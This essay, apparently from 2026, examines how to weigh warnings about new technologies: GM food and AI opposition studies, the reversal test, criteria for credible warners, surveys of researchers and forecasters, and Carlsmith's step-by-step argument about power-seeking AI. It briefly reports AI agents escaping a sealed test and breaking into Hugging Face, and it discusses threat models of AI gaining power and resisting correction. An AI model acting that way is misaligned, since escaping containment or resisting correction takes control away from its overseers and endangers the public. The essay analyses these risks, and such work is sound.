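In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) tested whether opponents might hold firm because they have studied the subject closely. They asked 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it on seven-point scales. Participants then judged 15 statements about science, five of them about genetics. One statement, for example, was about whether electrons are smaller than atoms. With full confidence, a correct answer earned three points and a wrong one lost three, so the best possible score was 45.

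Quiz scores fell by about 1.35 points and self-rated understanding rose by about a quarter of a point with each step up the opposition scale. That puts the most extreme opponents roughly eight points below the mildest on the quiz and a point and a half above them in self-rated understanding.

In a separate study of about 500 people each in the United States, France and Germany, strong opponents rated their own knowledge more highly in all three countries, but their quiz scores were lower by a statistically significant margin only in the United States. Fernbach and colleagues think the French and German quiz results are probably false negatives, since older survey data showed a significant decline in 20 of 25 European countries. They also repeated the American study with the questions in a different order, in case people had claimed knowledge to justify an opinion they had just given, and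 got almost the same result. The pattern held for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change, where American opinion follows party lines.

In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, written for the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, Robinson (2019) complained that the study labelled opponents ignorant extremists. It is fair to object to how people use the result, because a quiz about electrons and DNA does not measure what someone knows about herbicide use or the seed trade. A person can score badly on it and still be right to distrust a company.

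In the repeat of the American study, 73 per cent of participants gave food safety or health as the main reason for their concern. So most people who oppose GM food present their objection as a factual claim, which researchers can test. Leading scientific bodies judge the GM foods now on sale to be no riskier than conventional ones. If many opponents accepted that judgement and still objected, this would be much stronger evidence of moral absolutism than answers to a hypothetical question.

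### Opposition to AI

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist, and her colleagues, including Inbar, asked the same kind of question about AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint first posted in 2025. They report that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. In a revised version that separates the results by use, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits, but this was not true of the fourth use studied.

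The economics blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reproduces the researchers' summary of further work. They analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that language about AI was at least as moralised as language about GM organisms and vaccines. Moralisation rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They also invited earlier participants back, 75 and 573 days later, to do a task in which using AI would have helped them. People whose moralisation scores had been one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher used AI 42 per cent less.

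The delay of up to 573 days is the strongest part of this evidence, because the participants could not have invented their moral view to excuse what they did in the task. The evidence shows that the attitude lasts and that people act on it even to their own disadvantage. It does not show that they were wrong about AI, because a person who believes that AI firms exploit artists would also avoid AI in a task where it helped.

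The researchers also found that attitudes to all four uses were correlated, as if they came from one underlying attitude. They took this to mean that a moral feeling comes first and the arguments later. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that order, and a general factual belief, such as that AI companies are reckless, would produce the same pattern.

People distinguish between uses of AI when asked about them in detail. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), participants could mark each use as risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or harmful to accountability. About 42 per cent marked AI drug discovery as risky, against 16 per cent for an AI that orders groceries. More than half marked customer service without any human involvement as harmful to accountability, but only a fifth marked the grocery AI that way. These judgements look like assessments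 of consequences, even if feelings also influenced them.

These surveys also mostly cover everyday uses of AI, such as art and romantic chatbots. How people feel about those uses doesn't help judge whether a warning about sabotage or loss of control is sound.

### The reversal test

Another kind of opposition comes from attachment to the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. For example, researchers surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service at higher rates and the other with unreliable service at lower rates, and offered both the same six combinations of reliability and rates. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's service. In the second, 58.3 per cent kept the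 unreliable service and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Random differences in taste are unlikely to explain why each group preferred its own arrangement.

Bostrom and Ord suspected that the same bias lay behind opposition to the genetic enhancement of intelligence, and they proposed a test for it. They assumed that the method was medically safe and affordable, so that only the long-term consequences were in dispute.

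1. A critic says that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall. People might become bored more easily, invent worse weapons or oppress those without the enhancement.
2. Ask the critic whether safely lowering average intelligence would be good. Nearly everyone says that it would be bad.
3. The critic now holds that a small move in either direction would make things worse. In mathematical terms, the present level is a local optimum, a point better than those close to it on both sides.
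4. Ask why. If the critic has no good answer, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument depends on how rare local optima are. Someone who stops at a random point on a hilly road is rarely at a summit, and should have some evidence if they claim to be. Evolution, nutrition and schooling produced the current level of human intelligence, and nobody chose it because it was best for society.

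Bostrom and Ord consider several ways a critic can meet the challenge. One is to argue that evolution has already found the best value. This works for the ratio of heart size to body size, because a worse ratio would have been fatal, but it works less well for intelligence. Large brains once used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and both constraints are weaker now. Evolution also favours traits that spread genes, which need not be the traits that make lives go well.

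Transition costs are a better reply in some cases. The United States could reasonably keep its customary units even if the metric system is superior, because switching is expensive. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord answer that schools would have to change their curricula only once, while the benefits would last. They accept the reply for height, because making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings with no obvious gain.

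The objection from risk is the hardest to dismiss. A critic may admit that a higher level of intelligence could well be better and still fear a small chance that it would be much worse. Bostrom and Ord respond that the uncertainty also includes unexpected benefits, and that a more intelligent population would be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. They imagine a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people, and failing to foresee literature or medicine. The example is persuasive partly because readers know the outcome and most are glad of it. If the bad outcome is irreversible and the benefits can wait, caution may be right even if the average outcome is good.

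Critics have also appealed to fairness. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in reply to Bostrom and Ord, concedes that enhancement could benefit the person who receives it but argues that the rich would get it first, at the expense of those who could not afford it. Bostrom and Ord had anticipated this objection and asked whether, by the same reasoning, the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, which few people would accept. But they admit in a footnote that changing the welfare of an average person in either direction increases inequality, so on that measure alone the present level is a local optimum.

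Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered another defence of the status quo. He held that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. For example, a person who declines to swap an old friend for a more amusing one has not miscalculated. On this view, the critic need only claim that the present level is valuable and already here, not that it is best.

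### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second version to deal with several of these replies at once. In their story, with numbers added here for illustration, average intelligence is 100 on some scale, and a chemical contaminates the water supply and threatens to lower it to 95. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five points, so people take it and stay at 100. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and without further action the average will rise to 105.

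Nobody would want to put the poison back to stop the average from rising to 105. A population that accepts 105 has therefore accepted the result of enhancement. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if the water had never been contaminated, since the outcome would have been the same. Concerns about evolution, transition costs and risk still apply when the poison clears, and people who would let the average rise have already taken them into account.

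By the time the poison in the story clears, a whole population has lived with the therapy for years, and doctors know far more about its side effects than they did on the first day. Bostrom and Ord exclude this difference by assuming the therapy is medically safe from the start. For a real technology, early uncertainty about safety is often the main objection, so a critic could consistently refuse the therapy now and welcome the rise later.

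### Applying the reversal test to AI

The reversal test applies to the pace of AI development because that pace can go up or down. Yearly growth in the computing power used to train the largest models is a rough measure of it. Someone who thinks faster growth would be bad should say whether slower growth would be good. People who campaign for a slowdown say it would, so they pass the test. They may be wrong about the danger, but they want a change, so they cannot be clinging to the present pace. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, also passes, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

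People who object both to speeding up and to slowing down development have to explain why the pace that competing companies happen to have reached is the best one. They may be able to, for instance by arguing that a slowdown would hand the lead to a less careful rival and that acceleration would leave too little time for safety testing.

The result can change with the choice of measure. A person who wants to stop at today's level of AI capability usually does not want to return to the models of five years ago. Measured by capability, they are defending the status quo, and under the test they must explain why. They could reply that today's level is a good place to pause because people have had some experience with existing systems and none with the next ones. This is the argument from risk again, and its strength depends on how much people would learn during a pause and what they would lose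 by it.

The test fails when a proposal doesn't involve a quantity that could go up or down. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a yes-or-no decision that can't be undone once others have copied them. Building a system that might escape human control has no opposite either. Bostrom and Ord note that even with a continuous quantity, the test weakens as the proposed change grows, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore weaker for a 400-point increase in intelligence than for a four-point increase, and weaker for an enormous increase in AI capability than for a modest one.

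The test also misses some fixed opinions. Someone who wants no GM food at all believes less is better, down to zero, and so passes easily even if no evidence could change their mind.

### Repugnance and refusal on principle

Leon Kass, an American physician and ethicist, argued that a strong feeling against a technology can be a form of knowledge. His 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance" opposed human cloning. It appeared in *The New Republic* a few months after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asked whether anyone could give an argument adequate to the horror of incest between father and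 daughter, or of eating human flesh. If not, he thought, the lack of an argument is no reason to stop judging these acts wrong.

He is right that people hold some moral beliefs more firmly than any argument for them. In psychology experiments, participants who read about consensual sex between siblings, or a family that eats its dead dog, keep calling it wrong even after the experimenter has removed every harmful consequence from the story. But revulsion has been an unreliable moral guide. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and many who disapproved felt disgust. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that societies have repeatedly used disgust to exclude groups such as Jews and homosexuals. People therefore need some reason besides the revulsion itself to judge whether it is wise or prejudiced.

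A person can also refuse on principle without feeling disgust. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, objected to the genetic design of children partly because it gives the living an unjustified power over people not yet born. Perfect results in a medical trial would not refute this objection, because he was not predicting an injury. Many people likewise think it wrong to buy and sell human organs even if a market would make people better off on average. Bostrom and Ord say their tests cannot fully address such objections and can only check the accompanying claims about consequences.

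People often make factual and moral claims together. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed the reasons people gave and found that those who moralised AI typically defended their view in practical terms. Someone might say that GM food causes cancer and that they would oppose it even if it did not. Biologists can examine the first claim, but the second needs a moral argument. Disproving the cancer claim does not answer the moral objection, and a strong moral objection is not evidence that GM food causes cancer.

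A principle can also do more harm when its holder applies it to other people. A shopper who avoids GM food bears most of the consequences. A ban on golden rice, which scientists modified to supply a source of vitamin A, could harm children in poor countries who lack the vitamin. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and how moral convictions form.

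## What the source of a warning tells us

Few people can check a warning about gene editing or AI for themselves, so most judge it partly by who is speaking. The speaker may know more about the technology than the audience does, and may also gain or lose by raising or calming alarm.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism at the White House, and his co-author R. P. Eddy tried to turn this kind of judgement into a procedure. Their book *Warnings* (2017) starts with seven disasters that an expert predicted but nobody acted on, including the flooding of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke claims that Cassandras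 and their warnings share traits that should make it possible to distinguish them from a Chicken Little in advance.

Clarke described the template to Big Think, a video site. It has four headings.

- The warner is a recognised expert who works from data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for speaking up.
- The decision-maker is hard to identify, has other plans or cannot follow the argument. Harry Markopolos took his calculations about Madoff to American financial regulators six times.
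- The issue is complex, would require large changes, has never arisen before or sounds like a film plot.
- The critics dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong.

Clarke and Eddy then applied the template to seven people whose warnings nobody could yet confirm. One was Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley and co-inventor of CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. She told them she feared that others would misuse it, for example to make biological weapons, and the three discussed whether a government might create super-soldiers. In a Big Think video, Clarke says Doudna fits the template because she is an expert with plenty of data, the danger is new and resembles Hollywood fiction, and it is unclear whose job it is to police gene editing across borders.

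Doudna knows what CRISPR can do to a cell, but whether a government would breed soldiers, as she fears, is a political question outside her expertise. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor who owned stock in CRISPR companies similarly noted that people mostly agree about what the technology can do but are much less clear about what anyone wants to do with it.

Clarke and Eddy's candidate on AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that AI far more capable than people could escape their control. Clarke at first saw no problem, because he thought people could unplug the computer. Eddy changed his mind by pointing out that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, and the two men looked for an expert only after that. Yudkowsky easily fits the headings about the issue and the decision-maker, because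 the event would be unprecedented, is familiar from films and, in his view, calls for an international treaty. He fits the description of the warner less well, because he has spent his career on a single prediction of disaster, and nobody can collect data on a superintelligent system before one exists.

### Why traits of true warnings are not enough

Clarke and Eddy derived their criteria from warnings they already knew to be right. A researcher also has to know how common a trait is among false warnings to tell whether it separates them from true ones. Mazur's list contained both kinds, so he could say that warnings from research institutions proved true more often.

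Suppose every true warning in a large sample came from a recognised expert, and so did 80 per cent of the false ones. Knowing that a warning came from an expert would then multiply the odds that it was true by only 1.25, raising Mazur's starting figure from 58 to 63 per cent. Clarke and Eddy looked for experts whom others had ignored, so expertise was almost certain to appear in their sample.

Many of the criteria also explain why people ignore a warning without showing that it is true. A warning that is new, sounds like science fiction and is no particular official's responsibility will be hard to act on whether it is right or wrong. When the reviewer applied the template to Madoff, a known fraud, he concluded that he would have given the warnings fairly low priority. He tried several other warnings, including the spoof campaign against "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water, and answered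 each with "a firm 'maybe'". He also doubted the book's praise for an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, since thousands of equally competent people publish warnings about particular companies. A reader of *Cultivating Cassandras* made a similar point in a comment: someone who started a blog for every large city and predicted an economic crash in each would be right about a few, but would deserve no credit.

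One of the criteria seems better than the others at separating true warnings from false ones. Clarke told an audience at MIT, as MIT News reports, that genuine Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. A false claim is less likely to survive that, provided the data can settle it. The test is harder to apply when they can't, as in Clarke's own example of James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects the sea to rise much faster than the United Nations panel does. Other experts never told Clarke that Hansen's data were wrong, only that he made leaps of faith. Hansen replied that to meet their standard he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly. That is a reasonable reply, but he could give it even if he were mistaken about Greenland.

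### Manufactured doubt

Experts who reassure can have motives as strong as those of experts who warn. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee describes how companies mounted "product defence" campaigns when early evidence suggested their products were harmful. Makers of tobacco, lead, asbestos, beryllium and benzene used the ordinary uncertainties of science to argue for delay. The tobacco industry paid experts to say smoking was not a problem, and its public relations firms used the term "sound science" to mean science that supported the industry.

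After public health scientists raised the alarm about leaded petrol in 1925, the industry kept a virtual monopoly on studies of it until the 1970s, so regulators had little independent evidence. The industry also argued that "normal" levels of lead in blood were natural and therefore safe.

Evidence of harm can be scarce without any deception, because few people have looked for it. In that case, a statement that there is no evidence of harm means little. Gee reports that the European Union spent about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on possible hazards. Between 1992 and 2002 the US Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology research, about 1 per cent of it on risk. In the United States, 26 academics complained that seed companies' ownership of genetically modified seeds was holding back their research.

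But Gee's cases are almost all hazards that later proved real. A company would also defend a harmless product, so a defence campaign is not evidence of danger, though it is a reason to give the company's reassurances little weight and to look for people who do not depend on the company.

A financial interest can make a judgement more accurate. The insurers who declined to cover asbestos workers by 1918 acted from self-interest and were right about the danger. An insurer that underestimates a danger pays more in claims, and one that overestimates it loses customers, so insurers profit from being accurate. A cigarette maker in the 1950s had no such incentive to judge the danger of smoking accurately.

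### Accusations of hype and of a cartel

Critics say that AI companies profit from fear of their own products. They usually argue that warnings of extinction are advertising, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), said that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

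Others accuse the companies of wanting regulation. Marc Andreessen, in the essay that called fear of AI a moral panic, wrote that some chief executives stood to gain from rules that would create a cartel of approved AI suppliers and protect them from start-ups and open-source software. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

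These accusations partly contradict each other. If talk of doom weakens the case for regulation, a company that wants regulation to hold back rivals should avoid such talk. Companies may have different aims, but then an accuser has to say which company wants what. The accusers also have interests. Andreessen's firm, for example, invests in technology start-ups that strict rules could burden.

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, which historians used to show that the companies had manufactured doubt about the harms of smoking. Comparable evidence against AI companies would be messages in which executives privately dismissed the danger they described in public, or lobbying for rules written so that only the largest firms could comply. Arguing only from who benefits is weaker, because nearly every statement about AI benefits somebody. A commercial motive also cannot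 explain warnings from people with no AI product to sell, such as the university researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Proving that a company had a motive for its warning would not settle whether the danger is real. It would mean that the company's warning, like any reassurance it gave, should count for little, and that others should examine the evidence.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

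A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose by giving it, because people seldom accept a loss for a claim they don't believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees of a company warn the public in 10 per cent of cases where its product is dangerous and in 1 per cent of cases where it is safe. Their warning multiplies the odds of danger by ten. Campaigners who raise money through alarm might warn in 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and 60 per cent of the safe ones, so their warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to about 53 per cent after hearing the employees, or to about 14 per cent after hearing the campaigners.

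In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which drew 24.1 million views. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that his warning was not a publicity exercise. According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but express more fear in private. If the warnings were hype, we would expect them to express more fear in public than in private, though this is one man's account.

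Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic and did not resign, supported him. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

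Some of these speakers sacrificed more than others to issue their warnings. Coxon gave up his job, although resigning can also bring fame. Employees of AI firms had already signed a joint letter in July 2026, but signing with colleagues is usually less risky than resigning because an employer cannot easily punish a whole group. Safety researchers who keep their posts have mixed interests, since raising an alarm may embarrass their employer but also make their own work seem more important. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind acknowledged her conflict of interest in an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research and invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her.

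The weight of a warning also depends on how many people could have given it. If 5,000 people worked at the leading laboratories and one in 1,000 would come to believe in doom whatever the evidence, five of them might resign and say so even if the danger were small. A single resignation is therefore weaker evidence than a count of how many colleagues agree, and interviews with volunteers do not provide that count. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on Palisade's project, reports that the organisation filmed 22 current and former laboratory staff and had released 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10 per cent. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that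 those with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams are over-represented.

### Ball's objection to insiders

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks they are poor judges of the danger. He points out that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon cited the recent case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who read the news could have given that example. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he reached his 10 per cent figure. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who also warns of extinction, makes claims about AI consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists.

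Ball is right that training language models does not teach anyone how to estimate the chance of extinction. Hinton acknowledges this in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, where he says "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and then calls 10 per cent not unreasonable. The objection applies equally to insiders who offer reassurance. Ball also criticises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

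But Coxon's position makes him a better witness to some of his claims than to others. He is well placed to report what colleagues say in private and whether the two companies act responsibly. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the Hugging Face break-in happened because OpenAI lacked proper security measures. If she is right, careless testing by laboratories is an important part of the risk, and employees know more about that than outsiders do.

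### What forecasters disagree about

If individual insiders can't supply a reliable probability, a large group of experts might do better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts took part, along with 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier prediction contests. Over four months they made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for accuracy. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but in most categories the two groups did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

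The institute's report gives these median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Specialists in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |

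The specialists thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction by an engineered pathogen a hundred times as likely.

Part of the gap may come from how people joined each group. Someone who thinks a danger is large is more likely to make a career of studying it, so worry can lead to expertise as well as result from it. Roughly four in ten of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing human extinction as a priority, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their status mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, when little usually changes. This may have selected for people who are good at discounting dramatic predictions, and nobody has tested them on events a century away.

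Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 per cent. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

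The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the specialists' figures. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but the results should count for much less than that because they share a cause, unexpectedly fast progress in AI. The four questions also concern AI's capabilities rather than whether it will kill anyone.

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on clean technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither specialists nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a simple rule that assumed no change. People who did well on these questions and people who did badly were equally worried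 about extinction, so the results do not show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

Superforecasters used to be more cautious than experts in their AI forecasts, but that no longer holds for every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 panel that estimated when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

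### What AI researchers say in surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the figures. The survey asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

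AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. If half of those who replied gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent, the share of everyone invited who would do the same could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, depending on the views of those who did not reply.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the real error is far smaller. She uses figures from the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people dropped out at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as the whole group, 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, though people who ignore surveys may still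 be less concerned.

Self-selection can strongly affect estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience at a public event on extinction risk gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. They answered before the event began, and their median was ten times the researchers' figure in 2023. Some of the gap came from differences in wording and date, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

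AI Impacts' sample probably also under-represents the people closest to the newest systems, because staff at the leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

The wording of a survey matters as much as its sampling. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2098, although the two events are nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, warns that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Because the researchers' dates shift by 56 years with the phrasing, their median of 10 per cent is a sign of serious and widespread doubt rather than a measurement.

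The threshold for counting a disaster matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That sounds far more alarming than the tournament's forecasts, but the paper counted a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

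Researchers who agree on the risk can still disagree about what to do. When researchers were asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than at present, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent no change. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how many people changed their minds.

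The 2024 survey also partly supports Ball on priorities. About 83 per cent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

### Price and Connelly's reply to *Nature*

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial similarly urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called stories of extinction "fearmongering narratives". Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian who then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They argued first that people can worry about both sets of risks at once, and that the two are connected.

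Their larger complaint is about how institutions treat warnings from experts. Their three rules for new dangers are to listen to the experts, as far as anyone can identify them; to expect experts to say unwelcome things and not hold that against them; and to remember that people with interests at stake may attack whoever gives the warning.

They illustrate the rules with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 when seals in a booster rocket failed after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had argued against the launch for hours the day before. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. Two of the 135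 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the parts they worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that researchers fear most. NASA also had procedures for hearing its engineers, though those procedures failed, and AI had no equivalent. Until one exists, they argue, influential bodies such as *Nature* share the duty to treat these warnings with care.

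In his longer version, Price adds that when one error is far worse than the other, the side whose mistake would do more damage must meet a higher standard of proof. Emergency departments test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that anyone who sets aside the risk of extinction needs a very strong case, and he doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to make one. He also objects to the editorial's suggestion that the scientists were diverting attention from real problems, since it questioned their motives without answering their arguments.

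Price acknowledges that there are prominent people on both sides. His argument shows that *Nature* dismissed the warning too easily, but not that the warning is true. A low bar for taking claims seriously would let in many false ones. Price asks sceptics whether they have estimated the chance that they are wrong. People who warn of extinction should likewise be able to explain their numbers, as Ball wanted Hubinger to do.

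## Checking the steps from technology to harm

One way to explain a number like Hubinger's 10 per cent is to list the steps that lead to harm and label each one by the evidence for it. A step is observed if somebody has seen it happen, inferred if it follows from observations through a known mechanism or a trend, and conjectured if only an argument supports it.

To illustrate the method, suppose a family runs an extension lead under a rug to power an electric heater, and a neighbour warns that somebody could die. The chances below are invented and cover one year.

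| Step | Chance, if every earlier step has happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A heavily loaded lead lies where people walk | Certain | Observed |
| Footsteps wear through the insulation | 10% | Inferred from worn leads in other houses |
| The damaged lead overheats | 10% | Inferred from how damaged cables behave |
| The rug catches fire | 20% | Conjectured, since nobody knows what the rug is made of |
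| The fire spreads before anyone wakes | 10% | Inferred from the working smoke alarm |

Multiplying the chances gives a risk of one in 5,000. If the family lifts the rug and finds bare copper, the second step becomes certain and the risk rises to one in 500. The family can also use the steps to decide where to act, since moving the lead interrupts the sequence with almost no effort. The figure covers only this route to a fire and leaves out other causes, such as a candle.

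### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the same method to the fear that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He starts from the premise that more money, influence or computing power helps an agent pursue almost any objective. A capable system with a flawed objective would therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction.

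Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true. In May 2023, superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, answered the same questions. The last column shows how a reader in late 2026 might assess the evidence.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% | Inferred from the trend |
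| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | Observed for weaker systems, inferred for these |
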